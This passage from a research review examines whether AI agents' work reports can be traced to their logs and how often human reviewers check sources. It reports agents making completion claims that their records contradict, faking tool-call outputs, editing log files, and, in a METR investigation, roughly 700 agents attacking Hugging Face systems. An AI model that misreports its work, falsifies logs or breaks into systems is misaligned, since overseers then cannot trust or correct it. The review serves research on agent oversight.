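| of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues found that the records contradicted nine of the 61 reports, or 15 per cent. The figure in SWE-chat is 37 per cent, but Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence. All nine were among the 40 reports that claimed completion, so a reviewer with little time should probably start with reports of full success.

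In four of the six contradicted reports on new agents, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output in both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. If the log stored a hash of the program at each run, comparing those hashes with the delivered file's hash would expose this mistake without a model having to judge anything.

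Some of the agents built in these tasks also misreported their work. In the tasks that extended existing agents, 13 of the 33 runs that delivered something produced an agent whose claims contradicted its own records in at least one test case. One such agent reported applying a change to the user's files exactly once, but its records show that it never applied the change. Wang and colleagues point out that even an entry marked "completed" in such an agent's log doesn't prove that the files reached the intended state.

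## Tracing findings to records in agent logs

The people and programs that checked reports in SWE-chat could consult the log behind each one. Someone who investigates an agent's actions later may receive only an extract, and the agent's explanation may cite its evidence by a short identifier such as "in-3". If nobody kept the table that connects "in-3" to a record, the investigator can't use the citation to verify the explanation, even when a likely source is visible.

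In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle this problem. They used saved runs in which agents did simulated banking tasks, such as paying a bill. Before each action, the agent had to explain what it was about to do and list the inputs it relied on. A fixed rule chose one action and one value per run. The rule applied to 64 of the 96 runs, and these became the test cases. A program computed the reference answers from the complete records, so the answers don't depend on anyone's judgement.

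### The account number on the bill

In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. In simplified form, the records are:

```
act-01  read_file    result: a bill to pay to UK12345678901234567890
act-02  send_money   recipient: UK12345678901234567890
                     inputs cited: [in-3]
```

The readers, two language models, had to determine whether the account number appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. The extract left out the user's request, so nobody could tell whether the number was in it. The log shows that the number was in the result of act-01. The output of the transfer repeats the number, but it doesn't count as an earlier record because the agent had already chosen the recipient.

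To find the cited records, let *H* be the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* the set of identifiers the agent cited, and *m* the table that gives the record for each identifier. The answer is

*J* = *H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*},

where the sign ∩ keeps only the records that are in both sets. Here *H* contains only act-01.result, and *B* contains only in-3. If the extract includes the row "in-3 → act-01.result", the answer is act-01.result. Without that row, nobody can work out *m*(in-3). The identifier might belong to the bill, but it might also belong to the user's request or another file.

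One of the readers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the table to find the answer, "act-01.result". It gave the same answer without the table, but only by a lucky guess.

### Scoring a correct guess

Yun and colleagues scored each answer for agreement and grounded correctness. Agreement means the answer matches the complete record, including parts the reader never saw. Grounded correctness means the answer is exactly what the extract justifies. If the extract doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, the grounded answer is that the evidence is insufficient, which they call a justified abstention.

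| Table | Reader's answer | Agrees with the complete record | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | act-01.result | Yes | No |
| Withheld | Insufficient evidence | No | Yes |
| Supplied | act-01.result | Yes | Yes |
| Supplied | Insufficient evidence | No | No |

A test that scored only agreement would reward the guess in the top row and penalise the careful reader in the row below.

The table was unnecessary in 36 of the 64 cases. In 18 of them, the agent had left out its list of inputs, and a reader can report that omission as a fact. In the other 18, the extract was enough to show that no cited record contained the value, for instance because no earlier record did. This is still a finding, even though it identifies no record. The remaining 28 cases needed the table, and without it their answers are unknown.

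### Results with and without the table

The other reader was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and both models ran without extended reasoning. The table covers the 28 cases that needed the identifier table.

| Reader | Identifier table | Justified abstentions | Supported answers | Unsupported assertions | Of these, in agreement with the complete record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
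| Sonnet | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet still found every record containing the value in all 64 cases, so poor searching doesn't explain its 26 unsupported assertions. It then assumed that the agent had cited one of those records. This was likely to be right, because the agent had done so in 24 of the 28 cases. In the other four, the cited records didn't contain the value, and an investigator without the table couldn't have identified those four.

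Seeing a citation seems to have made the readers more likely to guess. In an earlier experiment on the same cases, Yun and colleagues gave them the tool log without the agent's explanation or citations, and both readers abstained on the citation question every time. When the extract included the explanation but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28.

Across all 64 cases, the table raised Sonnet's grounded answers from 26 to 49 and Luna's from 38 to 49. Agreement rose much less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna, because many of the earlier guesses were already right. When each of the 13 banking tasks counts equally, Sonnet's gain in grounded answers is 32 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 15 to 51. Luna's is 14 points, but the size of its gain is uncertain because the interval runs from just above zero to 30.

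Changing the identifiers was no substitute for the table. When Yun and colleagues replaced names like "in-3" with random strings, Luna's unsupported assertions in the 28 cases fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26. Asking a second model wouldn't have solved the problem either. In 11 cases, both models gave the same unsupported answer and it matched the complete record, so their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

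Even with the table, each reader got 15 of the 64 cases wrong. Across both naming schemes, the readers gave 58 wrong answers when they had a table. They named an extra record in 26, abstained despite sufficient evidence in 21, and left out part of the answer in six. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the identifiers made no mistakes in any condition. It makes sense to give such lookups to a program and keep the model for questions that need interpretation.

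The study covers one simulated bank and two models, with one answer per model in each condition. It doesn't show how often real systems lose their identifier tables. The table proves only which record the agent cited, and the agent could have chosen the recipient for another reason.

This problem takes little work to fix. Whoever exports a log should include the table and the run's identifier, because "in-3" may refer to a different record in the next run. The same applies to the identifiers Codex gives to pieces of terminal output.

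### Invented identifiers

A model can also cite an identifier that doesn't exist. In *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)*, Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026) gave a small model, Gemma 3 4B, five entries from a security log and asked which was malicious. The model described roughly the right event but gave its identifier as 7c3f0a9e2b514d68 instead of 7c3f0b0a48.

Looking up the invented identifier would return nothing. Only one of the five entries begins with 7c3f0, but accepting a partial match would be another guess. Asking the model for its sources didn't help, because it cited four of the five entries. Fayyazi and colleagues identified the right entry by removing each one in turn and measuring how much the model's internal representation of its answer changed. Like ContextCite, this method measures how much an entry influenced the answer, not whether the entry supports it.

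### From a finding to the messages behind it

An analyst with hundreds of transcripts (records of an agent's messages and tool calls) can't read them all, so a language model often reads them and reports what it found. Docent is a tool for this. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that a Docent analysis combines exact database queries with "reading steps", in which a model answers a question about the material a query selects. In one example, a query selects 100 transcripts and a model summarises the mistakes in each. Another query gathers the summaries, and a model sorts them into five to ten categories.

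The analyst can require the model to cite specific passages in any text it writes. The prompt gives each transcript a short number, and the software keeps a table matching these numbers to the full identifiers. The banking extracts lacked such a table. If the model reads only the last five messages of a transcript, those messages keep their original numbers, so a citation still points to the right place in the full transcript.

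Citations become less direct when one step builds on another. In the example, the model that forms the categories sees only the summaries, and Transluce warns that "citations only reach as far as the prompt". A reader who doubts a category therefore has to check the summaries and then the transcripts. Transluce calls the plan, which lists every step, an "audit trail" for claims in the final report.

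Queries give exact counts, but the analyst needs to include run identifiers in the results to trace them to the evidence. Each identifier links to that run's transcript. A query for each model's average score returns one row per model and no run identifiers, so checking it takes a second query. Docent also returns at most 10,000 rows, so an analyst who lists every matching message and counts the rows could get too low a total. Counting within the query avoids this because it returns a single row.

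The tool's design also affects whether a model can abstain. One of the example forms in Transluce's documentation allows only the answers "match" and "no match", so the model has to choose one even when a transcript contains too little evidence. The analyst can add "insufficient evidence" as a third option, which would be worth doing because Transluce warns that models are more likely to hallucinate when the question can't be answered from the transcripts. It also warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably report a difference even if there isn't a valid one.

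The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a similar tool, Inspect Scout, with the company Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes "scanners", functions that read part of a transcript and return a result, such as whether the model refused a task or tried to use a tool it didn't have. According to Meridian Labs' *Transcript API*, a transcript in Scout contains the messages and events of a run.

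UK AISI's post recommends reading some transcripts by hand before designing a scanner, then checking a subset of the scanner's results against known answers. If the question is subjective, several people may need to judge the same transcripts. The post doesn't cover links from results to individual messages.

Links and validation catch different errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a refusal, and a scanner finds 18 of them but also wrongly flags 20 others. It reports 38 refusals, almost twice the true number. A reader could follow links to the messages and rule out the 20 false alarms. To find the two missed refusals, someone would have to check transcripts that the scanner did not flag.

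### A count of 700 agents

OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts behaviour across about 1,300 transcripts and estimates that roughly 700 agents took part.

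That number came from a classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went through all the transcripts in sections. For each section, it listed the most relevant entries in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or prepared to, explained each entry, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Every agent in the count should therefore have at least one entry that an investigator could open. Outside readers can't do the same, because the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and OpenAI limited the verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30.

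The investigators also had to check whether transcripts were missing. They took 100 random messages from a board the agents had used to communicate, and an AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact tool call | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 94.5 per cent.

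In an earlier round of this test, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts and could find the writer of just three out of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It later supplied a much larger set of transcripts. Without that set, the investigators couldn't have counted 700 agents, however good their classifier was.

Tracing messages to transcripts tests whether the dataset is complete, but not whether the classifier was right about each agent. In another search, for agents that considered alerting a human, only three to six of the ten examples the classifier returned were genuine. Taking part in an attack is probably easier to recognise, because it leaves many commands in the log. METR acknowledges that it relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and that they made errors. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and nobody noticed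 for some time.

The message counts are easier to reproduce because they came from fixed text patterns, many of which METR published. For example, a message that began with "zzASK" counted as a question or request. Excluding files, the published categories add up to 70,288 messages for the week of the incident, but elsewhere the report gives about 63,000 for the whole dataset. The lower figure may also exclude automated logs and coordination messages, since the total without them is 63,363.

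A correct link can still lead to a false record. Agents faked the output of some of their own tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique. Agents also edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR used, because a separate mechanism recorded them. Keeping a log out of an agent's reach protects it from later edits, but the log will still contain false output if the agent fakes it before the logging system receives it.

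## Experiments on whether readers check sources

A link in a work report can expose a misattribution only if a person or program opens it. Most studies of how often people open source links use chatbots and search engines, where the sources are web pages. In some newer experiments, participants review an agent's finished work, which is closer to reading a work report.

### Answers with real and random citations

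Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, paid 303 people two dollars each to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, each answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers. For 110 participants, the software searched Google for pages relevant to the finished answer and cited the top results. For another 87, it used random citations from earlier participants' questions, so a cited page could be unrelated to the answer.

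Ding and colleagues counted a check when a participant moved the mouse over a citation number to see the address behind it, so their count doesn't show whether anybody read a cited page. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.77 per cent). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once, averaging between two and three answers each.

Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Answers with random citations were trusted less than answers with relevant ones. According to the paper's abstract, they were still trusted more than answers without citations, but the main text makes that comparison directly only for random citations that participants had checked. Answers with those checked citations had an average trust rating of 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations,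 and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means monitoring them less. But participants chose when to check, so the experiment can't separate cause from effect. Readers who already doubt an answer may be more likely to look at the address, or a strange address may make them doubt the answer.

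Checking only a source's address is also a weak test for a work report. The address can show that a page about bread doesn't support an answer about the moon, but "results.csv" looks like the right source for a mean loss even if the agent took the number from the wrong row.

### Links that do not work

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested citations on a larger scale, with 4,927 participants representative of US adults. They showed participants answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness. One group saw reference links, which the researchers randomly made either valid or invalid (for example, hallucinated or broken).

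On average, links raised participants' trust and their willingness to share the answer, and invalid links had the same effect as valid ones. However, links raised trust significantly for only three of the nine queries.

The result gives no sign that readers noticed the invalid links, but it doesn't show why. People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none, but that comparison pools valid and invalid links. Participants may never have opened the invalid ones, or they may have opened them and trusted the answer anyway. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, bad citations did reduce trust compared with good ones. Perhaps readers notice an address on the wrong subject more easily than a plausible one that leads nowhere.

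Li and Aral also coloured parts of some answers to show how certain the model was. The colours lowered trust even when some marked high certainty, and participants spent less time on the coloured answers. Software that marks unverified outcome claims in a work report, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose, might also make readers more doubtful of the unmarked claims.

### Nine chat systems and a screenshot

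In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates used nine chat systems and judged the accuracy of the answers. The researchers did not mention references to the students, but recorded when they hovered over or clicked on one. The hover and click rates were both below 25 per cent for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking.

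The article doesn't specify what these percentages are out of. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so students hovered about twice per answer if the rate is per reference, or in roughly one answer out of five if it is per answer. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap" here, though satisfied students may have found the answers clear or already known them to be right.

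*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) measured how source icons affect people's opinions of an answer. Each of 5,151 US adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half the possible answers were wrong. One wrong answer told the user to water a snake plant every day, and another multiplied a force by a mass instead of dividing. The screenshot showed source icons, source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed, one of three displays of the model's confidence, or none of these.

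Participants trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than answers with no indicator. When the researchers then revealed whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between indicators disappeared. Before that, participants had judged accuracy poorly, rating correct answers an average of 3.78 on a five-point scale and wrong ones 3.63.

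Participants couldn't click the icons, which were part of an image, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people check sources. It suggests that signs of sourcing have little effect when readers see only one answer and can't open its sources. Li and Aral may have found a clearer effect because they used working links and several queries per person.

### Links from phrases to evidence

Checking a source takes time, and several designs try to reduce it. Traceable Text (Kambhamettu and colleagues, 2024) links individual phrases in a summary to the passages behind them, so a reader doesn't have to search a whole document. SymGen (Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) starts from structured data. The model writes a symbolic reference to a field in the data, and software replaces the reference with the value when it displays the text. In the warm-up report, the model would write something like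 this:

```
Mean loss fell from {before.mean_loss} to {after.mean_loss}.
```

The reader would see 2.31 and 2.24, each linked to its field. As in data-to-paper, the model can't mistype a value this way, but it can still choose the wrong field.

Other designs show the evidence on the same page. Warren and colleagues describe their earlier experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), in which drop-down buttons with evidence made people engage more with the sources when judging a factual claim. They also cite Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), who found that people who checked sources became better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though some of them still relied on wrong answers.

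Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested phrase-level links on the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm reviewed finished tasks, such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They had to decide whether each result was correct. The researchers compared three summaries of the agent's work:

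- Flowchart shows the agent's actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- Citation explains the result in a short text, with underlined phrases that open annotated screenshots.
- Specification lists the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent met, and the assumptions it made.

The researchers wrote the summaries and annotations by hand. The table shows how often participants reached the right verdict and how long they took, including time spent thinking aloud.

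| Summary | Right verdict on wrong results (%) | Right verdict on correct results (%) | Right verdict overall (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.1 | 91.7 | 57.1 | 391 |
| Citation | 52.2 | 83.3 | 62.9 | 390 |
| Specification | 65.2 | 100.0 | 77.1 | 525 |

With phrase-level links, participants still accepted or misjudged almost half of the wrong results. The study doesn't show whether links were better than no links, because every type of summary led to screenshots. Each type also had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the differences. The percentages fit 23 verdicts on wrong results per type, which means Citation beat Flowchart by only three.

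Several participants accepted a wrong result because they could see evidence for it. One wrote that the summary "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others relied on the agent's steps because they looked sensible, and missed a mistake in how it had carried out one of them.

### More confidence but no more errors found

In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with links to the agent's log, its screenshots and the websites it had visited. Twelve new participants used this interface for four tasks and the ordinary Magentic-UI log for another four. In each group of four tasks, two results were correct and two were wrong. The paper reports percentages and averages, and the counts below reproduce them.

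| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Right verdicts overall | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface didn't help participants catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct results that they no longer rejected. Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster on average, but those who missed an error were more confident that the result was right. Both effects are uncertain with so few participants.

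The ticks beside the requirements may have made participants too confident. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own log, so a requirement was ticked if the log recorded success, even when the agent had failed. In their first study, a participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Many confirmed the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text but missed an error elsewhere. One participant said they could verify particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Similarly, reviewers of the warm-up report could recompute the mean of five losses without asking whether the agent had run seven seeds.

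### Programmers who checked the wrong thing

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read and edit it, run it with their own inputs and question the agent.

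Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained (79 per cent), they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had skipped checking altogether. The table shows the main route to a fix. The other two fixes came from reading and editing the code by hand.

| Step | Cases (of 71) |
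|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases across the tasks, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

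The experiment had no citations, but it shows a limit on what citations can do. A report on the refund code could truthfully claim that all tests passed and link to the right log. A reader who opened the log would confirm the claim but not find the defect, because nobody had written a test for refunds. To notice the missing test, the reader needs to know which requirements the tests cover.

Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed 51 per cent of hidden defects, up from 28 per cent, although they were no more likely to do an extra check. They targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better, perhaps partly because of practice. Their confidence hardly changed.

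A visible failure may also briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a failed test, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

### Misplaced trust or a sensible saving of effort

Low rates of checking can mean that readers trust sources they haven't seen, or that they have better uses for their time. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the time lost if nobody notices it, and *c* the time the check takes. On average, checking saves time if

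*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

In the SWE-chat sample, about one claim in five was unfaithful (*p* = 0.2), and participants reviewing Magentic-UI's work caught about half of the wrong results (*d* = 0.5). At these rates, a four-minute review, close to the average in the Magentic-UI study, is worthwhile only if a missed error would waste more than 40 minutes. A ten-second look at a linked log line is worthwhile if a missed error would waste more than 100 seconds, assuming the quick look is as likely to reveal the error as the full review. These figures come from different tasks, so they only illustrate the trade-off.

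By this standard, most participants in the chatbot experiments had little reason to check. They lost nothing if an answer was wrong, and those in the study by Ding and colleagues could ask whatever they liked, including questions whose answers they may have known. One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more on a serious one. The lower trust ratings for checked answers also fit this explanation, because a reader with limited time should check the answers that seem doubtful.

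But saving effort doesn't justify being more certain. A reader who doesn't open a link hasn't learned whether its target supports the claim. If the reader knows that links are usually valid, seeing one may justify a little more trust, but Li and Aral found the same increase in trust when the links were invalid. Saving effort also doesn't easily explain why programmers who missed defects were so confident, since most of them had done extra checks and thought these were enough.

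The evidence therefore supports both explanations, but for different behaviors. Leaving a link unopened is often reasonable when little depends on the answer, but treating an unopened link as checked is a mistake. A design that adds links without making errors easier to find can encourage that mistake. None of these experiments varied the consequences of an error. If participants stood to lose money for accepting wrong answers and still rarely opened the links, saved effort would be a much weaker explanation.

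### What this can show about engineers

Engineers who read reports on their own code could check sources more or less often than paid participants. The result affects their own work, they may know that a loss of 2.24 is implausible for their model, and they can open a diff in a tool they use every day. But they may also have seen the same agent succeed dozens of times and have several other reports to read that afternoon.

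Skill seems to help. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The advanced group had only seven members, and they were working on unfamiliar code. Frequent users of agents did no better than people who used them less.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers who oversee agents in their own work. Twelve worked for the same company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to review afterwards. Reports on experiments that run for days may be harder to check than anything these developers or the paid participants saw.

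The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to engineering teams. The 9.77 per cent that Ding and colleagues reported measures mouse movements over web citations, not how often engineers open test logs. The finding that people can become more confident without catching more errors is a better guide because it appeared among technology workers reviewing an agent's work, but it still needs testing with code and logs.

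Researchers could give engineers reports about their own repositories, with some of the figures linked to the wrong run. Half of the reports could show the commit and run number beside each figure, while the others would have only a link. The researchers could then record which links the engineers opened, which errors they caught, and how sure they were about the other figures.

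## Clicks, interviews and surveys from ordinary use

In those experiments, researchers chose the setting and the participants knew they were in a study. Records of ordinary use show what people do with sources when nobody has set them a task. The largest records are logs of clicks on web pages. They don't show why a reader clicked, or whether anyone checked a claim another way.

### Reference clicks on Wikipedia

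Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged how readers of English Wikipedia used its references over four weeks in March and April 2019. Code in the reader's browser recorded each click on a link in the reference section, and each time a reader hovered over a footnote number and kept the source's details on screen for more than a second. To limit the data to readers, the researchers removed bots and anyone who had edited an article during those weeks.

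Wikipedia readers clicked a reference in 0.29 per cent of page views, or about one in 340. This rate covers only pages with at least one linked reference, and repeated views of a page in the same browser tab count once. The rate was 0.56 per cent on desktop and 0.13 per cent on mobile. Desktop readers held the mouse over a footnote in 1.4 per cent of page views. Of the 24 million web addresses that Wikipedia cited, 93 per cent received no clicks in the four weeks. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), which draws on the same study, reports over 14 million clicks a month on over 35 million reference links.

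Readers probably made many of these clicks to learn more rather than to check a claim. Piccardi and colleagues matched short articles with long ones on similar topics and of similar popularity. Readers clicked references in 0.68 per cent of views of the short articles and 0.27 per cent of views of the long ones. Articles that grew between October 2018 and April 2019 also had lower click rates once they were longer. This suggests that readers often open a source because the article doesn't tell them enough. References containing words such as "obituary", "wife" and "daughter" attracted more clicks than others on the same page, and curiosity seems a likelier reason for this than doubt.

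### Sources behind AI answers

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses data from an app that recorded the web addresses 900 US adults visited in March 2025. In April, the researchers repeated each of the 68,879 different Google searches in the data and found that 12,593 (18 per cent) produced an AI summary. Based on the next address each person had visited, people clicked a source cited in the summary in 1 per cent of visits to results pages with a summary.

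The method could miss some of these clicks. It matched only the first three sources in each summary, and the April summary may have cited different pages from the one the person saw in March. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, the researchers counted any click on it as a click on the summary's source.

People clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits with a summary and 15 per cent of visits without one. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data further and found that this difference remained after adjusting for the person and the kind of query. Their analysis adds no data from after March 2025.

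An experiment gives better evidence that the summaries caused the difference. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 US users of the Chrome browser in January 2026 and followed each for up to two weeks. A browser extension hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group. On searches that would trigger a summary, people who could see it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, while the others clicked 0.61. Agarwal and Sen later put the reduction at 39.8 per cent in an article for ProMarket. These figures exclude clicks on the summary's own sources, but they show that people open fewer ordinary results when an answer is already in front of them, as it also is for someone reading a work report.

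ChatGPT users open outside pages more often than the Pew figure might suggest. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found that 5.4 per cent of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions on US desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025 led to at least one visit to an outside website. The monthly rate rose from about 2.6 per cent to a peak of about 6.7 per cent as OpenAI extended web search to more users. The rate was 13.6 per cent, the highest for any kind of site, when most of the person's other browsing in the surrounding half-hour was on sites for developers. Engineers may therefore open sources more often than the public does, although the browsing records don't show what these users asked or why they left ChatGPT.

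### Different denominators

The rates in these studies count different events and divide them by different totals.

| Setting | Event | Counted per | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Click on a reference | Page view | 0.29 |
| Google's AI summaries | Click on one of the first three sources | Visit to a page with a summary | 1 |
| ChatGPT | Visit to an outside website | Session | 5.4 |
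| ChatGPT | Visit to an outside website | Household, over ten months | 25.6 |

The 19-fold difference between ChatGPT and Wikipedia is a poor measure of how often their users check sources. A Wikipedia page view may last a few seconds, while a ChatGPT session can include many questions. ChatGPT also answered some questions without searching the web, so those answers may have had no sources to open. Many visits from ChatGPT go to online tools, which users may open to do a task rather than check a claim.

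The two ChatGPT rows come from the same records. The rate per household is higher than the rate per session because a household that used ChatGPT many times had many chances to open a link. The records also contain 168,111 visits to outside websites, or 41 for every 100 sessions. These visits came from 5.4 per cent of sessions, which averaged between seven and eight visits each.

A rate per visit can't show how many people ever check. If each visit has an independent 1 per cent chance of a click, someone who makes 100 visits has a 63 per cent chance of clicking at least once. But the overall rate would also be 1 per cent if one person in a hundred clicked every time and the others never did. Laboratory rates, such as those Ouyang and Narechania recorded, can't be converted into any of these figures either.

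### Five thousand readers or three

Low click rates matter less when a text has many readers. Suppose that 1 per cent of readings of a report include a check and that each reading is independent of the others. In 5,000 readings, about 50 checks occur, and it is almost certain that somebody checks something. If *n* people each read the report once and each has a chance *p* of checking, the chance of at least one check is

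1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For three readers at 1 per cent, this is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent.

| Readers | Each checks with a 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 27.1% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65.1% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each reader has a 1 per cent chance of checking, the report would need 69 readers for an even chance of at least one check. With only three readers, each would need about a 63 per cent chance of checking to make at least one check 95 per cent likely. It is probably easier to assign the checking to one of them, as auditors do.

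These figures are for a check of anything in the report, and any one link is less likely to be checked. If the report has 40 links and each check opens one at random, a particular link has a 29 per cent chance of staying unopened even after 5,000 readings. With three readers who check this rarely, the chance that anyone opens it is less than one in a thousand, so they will almost never notice if it leads to the wrong run.

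Readers of the same text are also not fully independent. Authors who copy a citation from one another add to the number of readers without checking the source themselves. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short letter from 1980 reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotic drugs. By September 2026, Google Scholar listed more than 1,700 citations of the letter, often in support of the claim that opioids are not addictive. In 2017, Leung and colleagues showed that fewer than 20 per cent of the works citing it acknowledged that it covered only hospital patients.

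### What developers say about overseeing agents

An agent's work report often has only a few readers, so their habits matter more than the behaviour of web users. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents daily. They found that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise the developers' practice as spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

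One rule of thumb was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In the warm-up report, a developer who followed this rule would accept the change after confirming claim 2. The rule saves time, but it fails when the tests don't cover the fault, as with the refund code in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

The developers also did much of their oversight before there was a report to read. They set limits on the agent before giving it a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it while it ran, and reviewed the result afterwards. A count of opened links would capture only part of the final review. It would miss the earlier oversight, since a developer who watched the tests run has little reason to open the test log.

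The people who gave these accounts are probably better than average at oversight. The researchers looked for experienced users, and 13 of the 17 interviewees had been programming for at least seven years. Most were also colleagues of the interviewers, partly because developers elsewhere worried about confidentiality agreements. Employees may be reluctant to tell colleagues that they approve code they haven't read.

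There is less evidence from direct observation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. Four people are too few to estimate how often this happens. A work report comes at the end of the task, when attention may be lowest.

*Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Yet 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey covers users' preferences, not what they do when an agent reports reaching a milestone.

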